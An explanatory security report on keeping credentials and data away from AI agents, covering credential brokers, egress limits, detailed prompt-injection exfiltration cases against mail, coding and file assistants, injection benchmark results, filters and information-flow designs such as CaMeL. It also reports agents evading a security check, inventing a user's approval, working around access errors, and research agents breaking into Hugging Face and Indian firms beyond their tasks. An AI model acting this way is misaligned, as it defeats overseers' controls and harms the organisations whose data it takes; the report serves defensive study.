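Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in a sandbox could get at a secret held by a broker. They work for Corvic AI, and the broker they tested, Corvic Security Vault, is their own company's product. On September 27, 2026, they ran two experiments in its Python sandbox. The first used a connection to FRED, an economic data service, and the second used a connection to GitHub. They decided in advance what each of 16 probes should show:

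| Question | Probes | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Does the credential go only to its own service? | 7 | Three echo services, which return whatever they receive, showed no credential. OpenAI's API reported that authentication was missing. |
| Can code see it in its settings or its own requests? | 4 | The 20 environment variables contained no recognisable secret, nor did the request that the code prepared for GitHub. |
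| Is it in the sandbox's files? | 2 | None of 12 common credential files existed, and a search for attached secret stores found nothing. |
| Can code get a cloud identity instead? | 2 | Requests to the AWS and Google metadata services timed out after six seconds. |
| Does an approved request work? | 1 | GitHub accepted the request and identified the account. |

All 16 probes had the expected outcome, but the FRED connection did not work. FRED takes its key in the web address, whereas the connection sent it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately, because a connection can fail without leaking anything.

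The failure weakens the first experiment more than they acknowledge. They explain that the test needs a successful request as a control, since a sandbox that can't send anything will leak nothing. FRED's reply shows that the first sandbox had network access, but nothing shows that the broker added a credential to any request there. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because it had a successful control.

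Sixteen probes are also few. The researchers searched only for known credential formats, so they could have missed credentials in other formats. They did not test redirects, browser tools or an approved service under an attacker's control. They describe the work as a functional check rather than a certification.

There is some outside evidence about a different product, Anthropic's hosted agent service. *Securing Claude Managed Agents*, by the security vendor Pluto Security, examined the service from inside its sandbox in spring 2026. It found that credentials in Anthropic's vault never entered the sandbox, but the agent could see any secrets that a developer had put in the system prompt, a file or an ordinary environment variable.

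### What a broker leaves exposed

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without a broker. Each score is a likelihood from 1 to 5 multiplied by an impact from 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---:|---:|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
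| Secret leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Someone sets up a connection incorrectly | 9 | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connection has too much authority | 20 | 15 |

These scores are the judgements of people who built a broker, not measurements, but the reasoning behind the two highest remaining scores is sound. If a token can delete repositories, the broker will authenticate a request to delete one, so a repository can be lost even though the token stays secret.

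Prompt injection remains a threat because the attacker doesn't need the token. Planted text could tell the agent to read a private repository and post its contents in a public one. Both requests go to GitHub, so the broker would add the token to both. In Kenney and colleagues' scores for eight threats, a broker lowers injection's score by 13 points but leaves it the second-highest. They write that excessive authority and injection "move least", although injection's score falls by more than those of four other threats. Reducing either threat further depends on limiting what the token permits and checking each action outside the model.

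### Credentials that expire quickly

Where a broker isn't practical, a company can give the agent a credential that soon stops working. Compare a token that lasts 15 minutes with a key that the company replaces every 90 days:

90 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 129,600 minutes

129,600 / 15 = 8,640

A 90-day key is valid for 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. A thief who copies each at a random point in its life can use the key for 45 days on average and the token for seven and a half minutes. The difference matters most for copies in logs and transcripts, which a thief may not find for weeks.

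Expiry gives much less protection against a theft already under way. At 100 megabytes a second, a program could copy 45 gigabytes in seven and a half minutes. The calculation also assumes that the company replaces the key on time and cancels the old one, which many owners of leaked keys have failed to do.

Workload identity goes further by removing the stored key. The platform that hosts a program confirms which program it is, and another service accepts that proof and issues a temporary token. AWS defines the identity as belonging to an application rather than to particular hardware, so it can stay the same when the application moves to another machine. A cloud execution role works in much the same way. With either one, any code running beside the agent can keep collecting new tokens. The company is better protected if it gives the workload identity to a broker outside the sandbox.

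Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved credentials out of the sandbox instead of relying on tokens with limited permissions. In its first design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to plant text that persuaded Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then have used the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Narrower permissions would have helped, but choosing them means guessing what Claude can't do with a given token, and that guess becomes less reliable as models improve.

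Some credentials will remain visible to coding agents on developers' own machines. For these, Willison recommends using accounts with a strict spending limit and no access to production systems.

### Closing the network

A broker protects the credential but not the data that the agent retrieves with it. Egress control limits where that data can go. The strictest version is a sandbox with no network, which suits tasks where the agent already has everything it needs. In an example from OpenAI, an agent with its network disabled adds up a column in a spreadsheet file and saves the total.

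An agent in an offline sandbox may still have network access through tools that run elsewhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that OpenAI's service, not the sandbox, connects to remote MCP servers. If one of those servers can send mail, the agent can presumably still send it when the sandbox's network is off.

A private network is less strict and lets the agent reach a company's own database without giving it a route to the internet. Data can still leak through domain name (DNS) lookups, as researchers found with AgentCore, so the network also needs a DNS firewall. If the agent can reach Amazon's file storage, the company should allow access only to its own buckets.

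Anthropic's hosted service avoids the lookup problem by giving the sandbox no name resolver. Pluto found that a firewall also blocked direct connections, so code could reach the outside only through a proxy that checked every request. Its researchers tried removing the proxy settings, connecting directly to IP addresses and calling the metadata service, but every attempt failed.

Many agents need to reach some outside services. Their developers usually give the proxy a list of allowed destinations, often called an allowlist. A basic proxy checks only the destination's name, not whose account there will receive the data.

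### Google Forms as a receiver

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) details the attack mentioned earlier, in which a mail assistant could load images from an approved domain that also hosted Google Forms. Opening a suitable web address on that domain was enough to submit a form.

In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail. One message, which the user had not opened, contained hidden instructions that the user must be able to give feedback on the search results, along with the address of the attacker's form. The assistant added text from the other messages to this address and presented it as an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form.

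One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. In other tests, PromptArmor obtained the full text of several messages containing financial, legal and medical information. Data could also leak through the assistant's web search, which the list of image domains did not restrict. The search could open any address, including one on an attacker's server.

PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released its first fix on Tuesday. The same trick worked on OpenAI's Codex four months later. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how an email made Codex send other emails to a Google Form, again through an image. OpenAI has since fixed this.

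In both cases, displaying the answer triggered the request. Such a request may never pass through a proxy around the sandbox, so developers also have to control what the user's browser or app can load.

### An AI vendor's own file service

The Claude Cowork theft mentioned earlier went through Anthropic's API, which Anthropic could not remove from the list of allowed destinations because Cowork needs it to work. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release, describes a user who connected a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a Word document disguised as a skill for analysing them. The document contained an instruction, in white one-point type, for Claude to upload the largest file it could find, using the attacker's API key.

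PromptArmor demonstrated this with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and made a variant work with Claude Opus 4.5. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but had not fixed the flaw by the time it released Cowork.

Anthropic later added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and accepts only requests with the token issued for the current session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic put this check in Cowork's virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests.

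Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as permission to use every function at that address, not just to connect. This is a better way to judge entries, but it makes approving a large site much harder, because the administrator has to know whether any part of the site can store or forward what it receives. The answer may change when the site adds a feature.

Restricting the type of request gives some protection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for Codex's cloud version that allows only requests meant for reading. This would block an ordinary file upload, but the Superhuman attack used the kind of request the setting permits. OpenAI also offers a preset list of about 70 domains for installing software, including google.com and github.com. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* warns that data can still leave through domains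 on this list.

### What the major developers have built

Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer ways to keep credentials away from the code that an agent runs, but their products differ in how much they protect by default:

| Product | Where credentials are | Network access for the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox | On the user's machine, in files the agent may be able to read | Blocked by default |
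| Claude Cowork | In the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine | Limited to a list |
| Claude Managed Agents | In a vault, if the developer uses it | Unrestricted by default when Pluto tested it |
| Codex cloud | Available during set-up, then removed | Off by default |
| OpenAI-hosted sandbox | In a vault, if the developer uses it | On by default |

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but blocks the network, so in the phishing exercise it could have stopped Claude from sending the AWS file, though probably not from reading it. The sandbox also makes approval less tedious because it reduced the number of permission requests by 84%. Users had been accepting about 93% of requests.

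According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, set-up scripts in Codex cloud can use secrets and the internet to install what a project needs, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts. This works well for a password needed only to download a private package, but it doesn't help if the agent needs the password later. The password also remains available throughout the task if a developer enters it as an ordinary environment variable instead of a secret. A set-up script that writes a secret to a file could also leave it for the agent to find.

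For credentials that the agent does need later, both companies' hosted services give the sandbox a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real credential in outgoing requests. Developers using OpenAI's service can set one list of addresses the sandbox may connect to and another of addresses where the proxy may send the credential. Anthropic's service also separates the two, but lets developers leave a credential unrestricted. Anthropic's *Credentials* says that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the credential can go. If the network is also unrestricted, an attacker could use planted text to make the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real credential on the way.

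When a developer replaces a key, Anthropic's running sessions use the new one on their next call, according to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, while OpenAI's sandboxes keep the old one until the developer starts a new session. OpenAI also warns that deleting a credential from its vault does not cancel it with the service that issued it or stop a session that is using it.

Developers who run the sandbox themselves still have to put one OpenAI key inside it, where the agent's code can read it. OpenAI restricts that key to connecting a sandbox to its service, which limits the damage if the key leaks.

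The separation between model and secret is weaker on a developer's own machine. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes an add-on for Claude Code and Codex that lets the agent write a reference to a secret in a command. A small program replaces the reference with the real value when the command runs, and the add-on blocks the agent's direct attempts to fetch the secret. But the command still receives the real value, so if it prints its settings, the secret enters the model's context window. AWS calls the add-on "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary".

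A vault also puts many credentials in one place, as Salesloft's Drift did. AWS says its vault releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that obtained it. Anthropic warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can use that workspace's vaults. Someone who steals that key may not be able to read the stored secrets, but could start an agent that uses them.

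## Can the model itself, or a filter around it, be relied on to hold data back?

Some agents, such as one that answers customers from their billing records, have to read private data and write to people outside the company. A broker can hide the agent's credentials and a proxy can limit where it connects, but something still has to decide whether each message may leave. Developers can train the model to judge this well, put filters around it, or run it inside a program that tracks where each piece of data came from.

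### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes prompt injections, so that the models learn to ignore the planted instructions and still finish the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, shows that indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77%. The earlier rate is for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). But GPT-Red also supplies the attacks for this test, so Astra may have trained on similar ones.

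Outside tests are better evidence. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents, and builds a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 of these attacks, in 37 scenarios, in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports results on a nearly identical set of 1,810:

| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts | Protection during the test |
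|---|---:|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | General misuse filters, but none aimed at injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI's safeguards switched on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | The public version, possibly with safeguards |

A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. For most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time.

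These rates depend heavily on which attacks are tested. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted rates from the same benchmark of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September the rates were 4.8% and 27.0%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, which is the most likely reason for the increase.

A fixed set of attacks also says little about an attacker who adapts. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who tailor their methods to a defence can break most of the published defences they tried. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by trial and error. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it would later attack, then gave it 200 attempts at each. The newest version of Shade produced these results against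 models that reason before they answer:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts with injection probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

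The probes are filters that inspect each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, and in this test it diverted about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The cybersecurity filter had therefore weakened the defence against these attacks, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. The lack of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself doesn't prove that it would have resisted everything, because the classifier may have diverted the most hostile requests.

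Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real life. A real attacker usually does not know the target's exact set-up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have quickly become better at resisting attacks. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attackers given 200 attempts eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September, Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 scenarios, with two successes in 2,800 attempts. The tests look comparable, since the February percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, although Gray Swan may have changed the attacker in between.

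Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded in auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. However, Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against the older Opus 4.7. Even if the 110 environments were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%.

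The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 browser scenarios. This result calls for similar caution, because the September attacks succeeded against the same model in 7 of the 110 environments when the safeguards were off.

Anthropic has released newer models since these tests. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 performed at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic has also released Fable 5.2, so the rates for Fable 5.1 describe the previous version. Mowshowitz reviewed the Fable 5.2 system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

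### Discretion when nobody is attacking

A model that resists strangers' instructions can still send data to the wrong person by mistake. OpenAI tested this by placing Astra in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution, but Astra leaked data in 4.3% of these tests, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also gave the models a policy that told them when to ask the user for approval. This cut Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's about the same, at 4.5%. Asking for approval helps only if the model notices that an action is risky, and Astra may have missed the risk in its remaining errors. OpenAI designed these cases to be difficult, so the rates do not predict how often Astra leaks data in ordinary work.

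OpenAI also trains Astra to include only the context that matters in the documents it produces. This could reduce the oversharing that researchers found in older models, but OpenAI presents it as an improvement in document quality, not as a promise to keep secrets.

Training can also teach a model to guess credentials. Some computer-use exercises in Fable 5.1's training accidentally rewarded this, and related cheating then appeared in exercises outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

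### What happens after 100 attempts?

A filter that stops 99% of attacks sounds reliable, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, and the result of each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A filter that stops 99.9% reduces this chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to about 63%. Those extra attempts may cost very little if each one is an e-mail.

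In practice the attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from an earlier Gray Swan test, which can be compared with what independence would predict:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios were easy to break and others withstood almost every attack. After 50 failures, the target is probably a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first.

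The formula may also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The formula is also misleading when an attacker sends the same message to 1,000 people who use the same assistant. If the assistants all respond the same way, the 1,000 messages amount to about one attempt, but if that attempt succeeds, it exposes 1,000 mailboxes.

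Layers of defence also work better when they fail independently. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat auto mode's probes and its tool-call classifier independently, because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions.

The Shade results show that a layer can help one model much more than another. Adding probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5 by 80%, but those on Sonnet 5 by only 19%. Sonnet 5 had already resisted most attacks without probes, and the attacks that succeeded may also have been hard for probes to detect.

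### Filters that search for secrets

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Many services give their keys a fixed length and prefix, so a short rule can find them. Scanners are useful against accidental leaks, because a forgotten print statement or an agent quoting a log usually reproduces a key exactly. They are less useful for passwords, which can look like any other word.

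An attacker can defeat a scanner by having the model encode the text, which means replacing its characters according to a rule. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original, but the encoded text doesn't contain the string that the scanner is looking for. Developers can make the scanner decode common formats first, but a language model can follow almost any rule an attacker describes, so no list of formats is complete. The model can also send the key in pieces or leave out its recognisable beginning, as happened in Microsoft's test of Claude Code's GitHub pipeline.

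Private facts are even harder to match because they have no standard format. "The directors have agreed to sell the Lyon factory" and "Production in Lyon will soon be under new ownership" share only the word "Lyon" but reveal the same plan. To recognise both, a filter has to interpret their meaning and have information that the sale is confidential.

A model may get around a filter even without an attacker. While Anthropic was monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, a faulty security check blocked all of the model's version-control commands. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it, and auto mode blocked the rewritten command. In another case, a check required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored,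 but because a model can report approval that was never given, a program should collect approval directly from the user.

OpenAI found similar behaviour more often in a test designed to provoke it. When GPT-5.6 Sol met a barrier such as an access-denied error, it looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. Still, when a filter blocks one request, the model may try another.

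### Filters that search for attacks

An injection classifier is a model trained to recognise planted instructions. Unlike pattern matching, it can recognise an attack phrased in new words, but attackers can disguise their instructions as ordinary text, as the EchoLeak e-mail and Shah's log entries showed.

Making a classifier stricter produces more false alarms. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results a day, one of which contains an attack. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results would raise about 100 false alarms a day. If each alarm stops the agent's work, the company using the agent will probably make the classifier less strict or let users override it.

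### Confidentiality labels

Data-loss-prevention systems can use labels that people or automatic rules attach to documents and messages. A company might label a merger plan "confidential" and forbid its AI assistant to process anything with that label. The rule works even if the text inside the document is encoded or paraphrased. But a person or automatic rule has to apply the label, and every program that handles the document has to obey it.

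In early 2026, a coding error caused Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat to summarise e-mails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where a company's policy was meant to exclude them. Microsoft detected the problem in January and began releasing a fix in February. It said nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see.

The harm was probably limited, since people were mostly getting summaries of their own mail. But companies use these policies to keep certain material out of the assistant altogether, and for several weeks they failed to do so. Customers had set the policies correctly and could not fix the program that failed to apply them.

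Labels can also get lost when a model writes new text. If an assistant summarizes a confidential message together with a public one, the summary needs the stricter label, but a program that labels only whole documents may give it none.

### Tracking data through a task

Information-flow control solves this by labelling every value a program handles. A value calculated from others takes the strictest of their labels. The program checks data's labels against a policy before sending it out. The policy checks on tool calls described earlier can look at a request's arguments, but flow tracking also records where they came from.

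*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this idea to agents. Its design, CaMeL, comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich and uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request but never the data that tools return, which goes to a quarantined model that cannot call tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan and tracks the labels.

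Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name. The planning model writes a plan that looks roughly like this:

```
notes    = read file "meeting notes"
address  = find Bob's e-mail address in notes
name     = find the name of the requested document in notes
document = read file name
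send document to address
```

An attacker who can edit the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own and added an instruction to send the payroll file as well. CaMeL would handle the task as follows:

1. The planning model writes the five lines before anything opens the notes, so the attacker cannot influence the steps.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels their contents with their source.
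3. The quarantined model looks for Bob's address and returns the attacker's. It also reads the instruction about the payroll file, but it has no tool for sending anything and can only fill in the two missing values.
4. The interpreter opens the document and records that only the user and Bob are allowed to read it.
5. Before the e-mail leaves, the policy compares the recipient with the permitted readers. The attacker's address is not among them, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

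Neither model had to recognise the attack. Even if the attacker had fully controlled the quarantined model's answers, the document would not have gone to an unapproved address without the user's permission. The same rule would stop an honest mistake, such as choosing the wrong Bob from an address book. It could also have stopped coding agents from publishing private screenshots, if the screenshots were labelled and the agents could publish only through the interpreter.

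CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the policy forbids. An attacker could still make the agent put false statements in a summary, or send Bob the wrong document if Bob is allowed to read it. If the policy lists too many permitted readers, CaMeL will let the agent send data to all of them. Information can also escape through side channels, for example if the number of web requests an agent makes depends on a secret. If the interpreter prompts the user for approval too often, the user may approve the attacker's address without looking at it.

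On AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL. AgentDojo's old attack rates are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models, but this comparison still helps show the design's drawbacks. The drawbacks are greatest for open-ended requests. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a colleague's list, the planning model cannot write the steps without reading the list.

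Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025), is more flexible. It keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. FIDES gives every piece of data one label for how far to trust it and another for who may see it. If the main model reads something untrusted, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy can then block sensitive actions.

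To avoid this, FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable that the main model cannot see. In the example, the main model could have a separate model extract the address from the meeting notes. The address would also stay in a variable, with its untrusted label, until the policy checked the e-mail. The main model can sometimes receive a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. In Microsoft's tests on AgentDojo, FIDES could complete a broad range of tasks with these guarantees. It still has to refuse a task if a sensitive step depends on the main model reading free text from a stranger.

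*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extended the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planning model writes a complete plan, including alternative branches, before it sees the screen. Agents built this way kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. The design also allowed a new attack, in which a misleading button or message could push the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

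### Is a low success rate good enough?

Some security specialists think that only limits outside the model should count as security. A company can test a model on thousands of attacks, but a real attacker can try one it didn't test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the problem of such attacks, a view shared by David C of the National Cyber Security Centre. By contrast, repeated attacks on the model don't give an account permissions it lacks.

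Others see the falling rates as real progress. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other test scores. On this view, several imperfect layers can make an attack take enough effort that most attackers give up or choose another target. Companies accept similar risks with spam filters and fraud detection.

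Schneier considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader replied that the paper Schneier cited as evidence that prevention is impossible was about jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. The reader also suggested that future models might not have to process trusted and untrusted text in a single stream. If so, the problem may lie in current designs and not in language models as such.

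The two sides disagree more about how much harm a single failure can do than about the evidence. For an assistant that summarises public web pages and holds no credentials, an attack success rate of 0.1% is probably acceptable, because a successful attacker gains little. The same rate is too high for an agent that reads all of a company's mail and can write to anyone, since outsiders can send it thousands of messages and may need only one to work. Better training and filters would make this agent safer, but its owner should assume that an attack will eventually succeed and choose its permissions accordingly.

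## Would anyone notice a leak, and what has to be done afterwards?

An owner who expects that an attack will eventually succeed also needs a way to detect it. Leaks through agents rarely look like break-ins. The agent has a valid credential and permission to read the data, so no request fails and no alarm goes off.

Suppose the log of the company with the sales agent shows that the agent's role read a customer list at three in the morning. Very different events could have produced that entry:

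| What happened | Identity in the log | What might look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prepared a scheduled report | The agent's role | Nothing |
| A user asked for data they should not see | The agent's role | Nothing, unless the log also names the user |
| The agent followed planted instructions | The agent's role | A file that the task did not need |
| A thief used copied credentials | The agent's role | The network address |

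Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (2026) calls the last case an "attribution gap", because AWS logs the thief's requests under the role's name. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, published a detection rule for it in July. Every five minutes, the rule checks for an AgentCore role that has successfully called an AWS service it had not called in the previous week. The rule would trigger an alert if a sales agent suddenly called AWS's identity service to look up its own identity.

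The rule would miss several of the thefts that researchers have demonstrated. If the sales agent reads from S3 every day, a thief who uses its credentials to read other files in S3 is not calling a new service. The rule also ignores calls to AgentCore and to AWS's store of container images because agents use both routinely, but Unit 42 and Mitigant reached other agents' code and memories through those services. Elastic also advises investigators to compare network addresses. This helps against a thief working from elsewhere, but not when planted text has misled the agent, because the calls then come from the agent's own machine.

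### What AWS records by default

CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, separates management events, such as creating a resource, from data events, such as using what is inside it. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, it logs management events by default but not data events. For an agent, the division works out like this:

| Activity | In CloudTrail by default? |
|---|---|
| Someone creates a code interpreter | Yes |
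| Someone runs code in it | No |
| The agent calls a tool through AgentCore Gateway | No |
| The agent reads a file in S3 | No |
| The agent calls a Bedrock model | Yes, but without the text of the prompt or answer |

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* recommends turning on data events for interpreters, since they can reveal people who run code there without authorisation. AWS charges extra for data events, and a company that turns them on after a leak gets no record of earlier activity.

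AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classes calls to Bedrock models as management events, which CloudTrail logs by default, so a company can see which role called a model and when. To keep the text of prompts and answers, the company has to turn on a separate feature, model invocation logging. Without that text, an investigator may know that an agent called a model 40 times in one night but not that the fifth prompt contained a password.

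Even a data event may not show what leaked. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, written during AgentCore's preview, shows log entries from which AWS had removed the contents of requests and responses. The host program's record of tool calls can fill this gap if it names the user and session and the agent cannot alter it. That record may contain secrets, so the company has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

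### Hugging Face and the agents from OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and searched for them.

The agents began with credentials that other people had left exposed in public. On July 10, one agent found 14 for Hugging Face accounts, all with write access, and shared them with the others, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Over the next two days, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials for its databases, messaging, code repositories and cloud accounts. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's findings by the IT company noze, describes one stolen credential that gave administrator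 rights on several groups of servers because of a set-up error.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* breaks the escalation into 12 steps. In ten of them the agents read something, and in the other two they made new tokens from something they had read. Delinea sells identity security, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the two companies' accounts of how the agents used credentials.

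Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reports that the company recovered a record of 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13, including preparation on other companies' systems. About two-thirds of the actions were on the weekend. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. The agents also read records of search queries. OpenAI's technical report adds that one agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

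Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it uses language models to sort through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. According to the summary by noze, however, several security tools had produced signals, but nobody combined them or raised their priority during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

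Finding out who was responsible took another week:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' network access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI picks up unusual identity-related requests on its research systems |
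| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert was OpenAI's own, but it came six days after the agents' last recorded action in the intrusion and three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The stolen credentials helped connect the two investigations, because each key is unique and both companies had found the same ones.

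OpenAI also found that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials during the same incident to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the services' owners.

### The Indian organisations that noticed nothing

In its *Advisories* on October 15, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, reported that several AI providers had disclosed that models under research and evaluation had reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through credentials and connection settings exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through cloud roles with overly broad permissions.

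None of the organisations had detected the access. They learned of it only because the AI providers reviewed their own records and reported it. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) notes that CERT-In named neither the providers nor the victims.

CERT-In does not say how many organisations were affected, and it learned of these cases from the providers, so "none" cannot be treated as a detection rate. An organisation that caught an agent and shut it out might never appear in such a list. The advisory shows that an agent can read confidential records without setting off any alarm, and that whether the victims find out can depend on someone else being honest about it.

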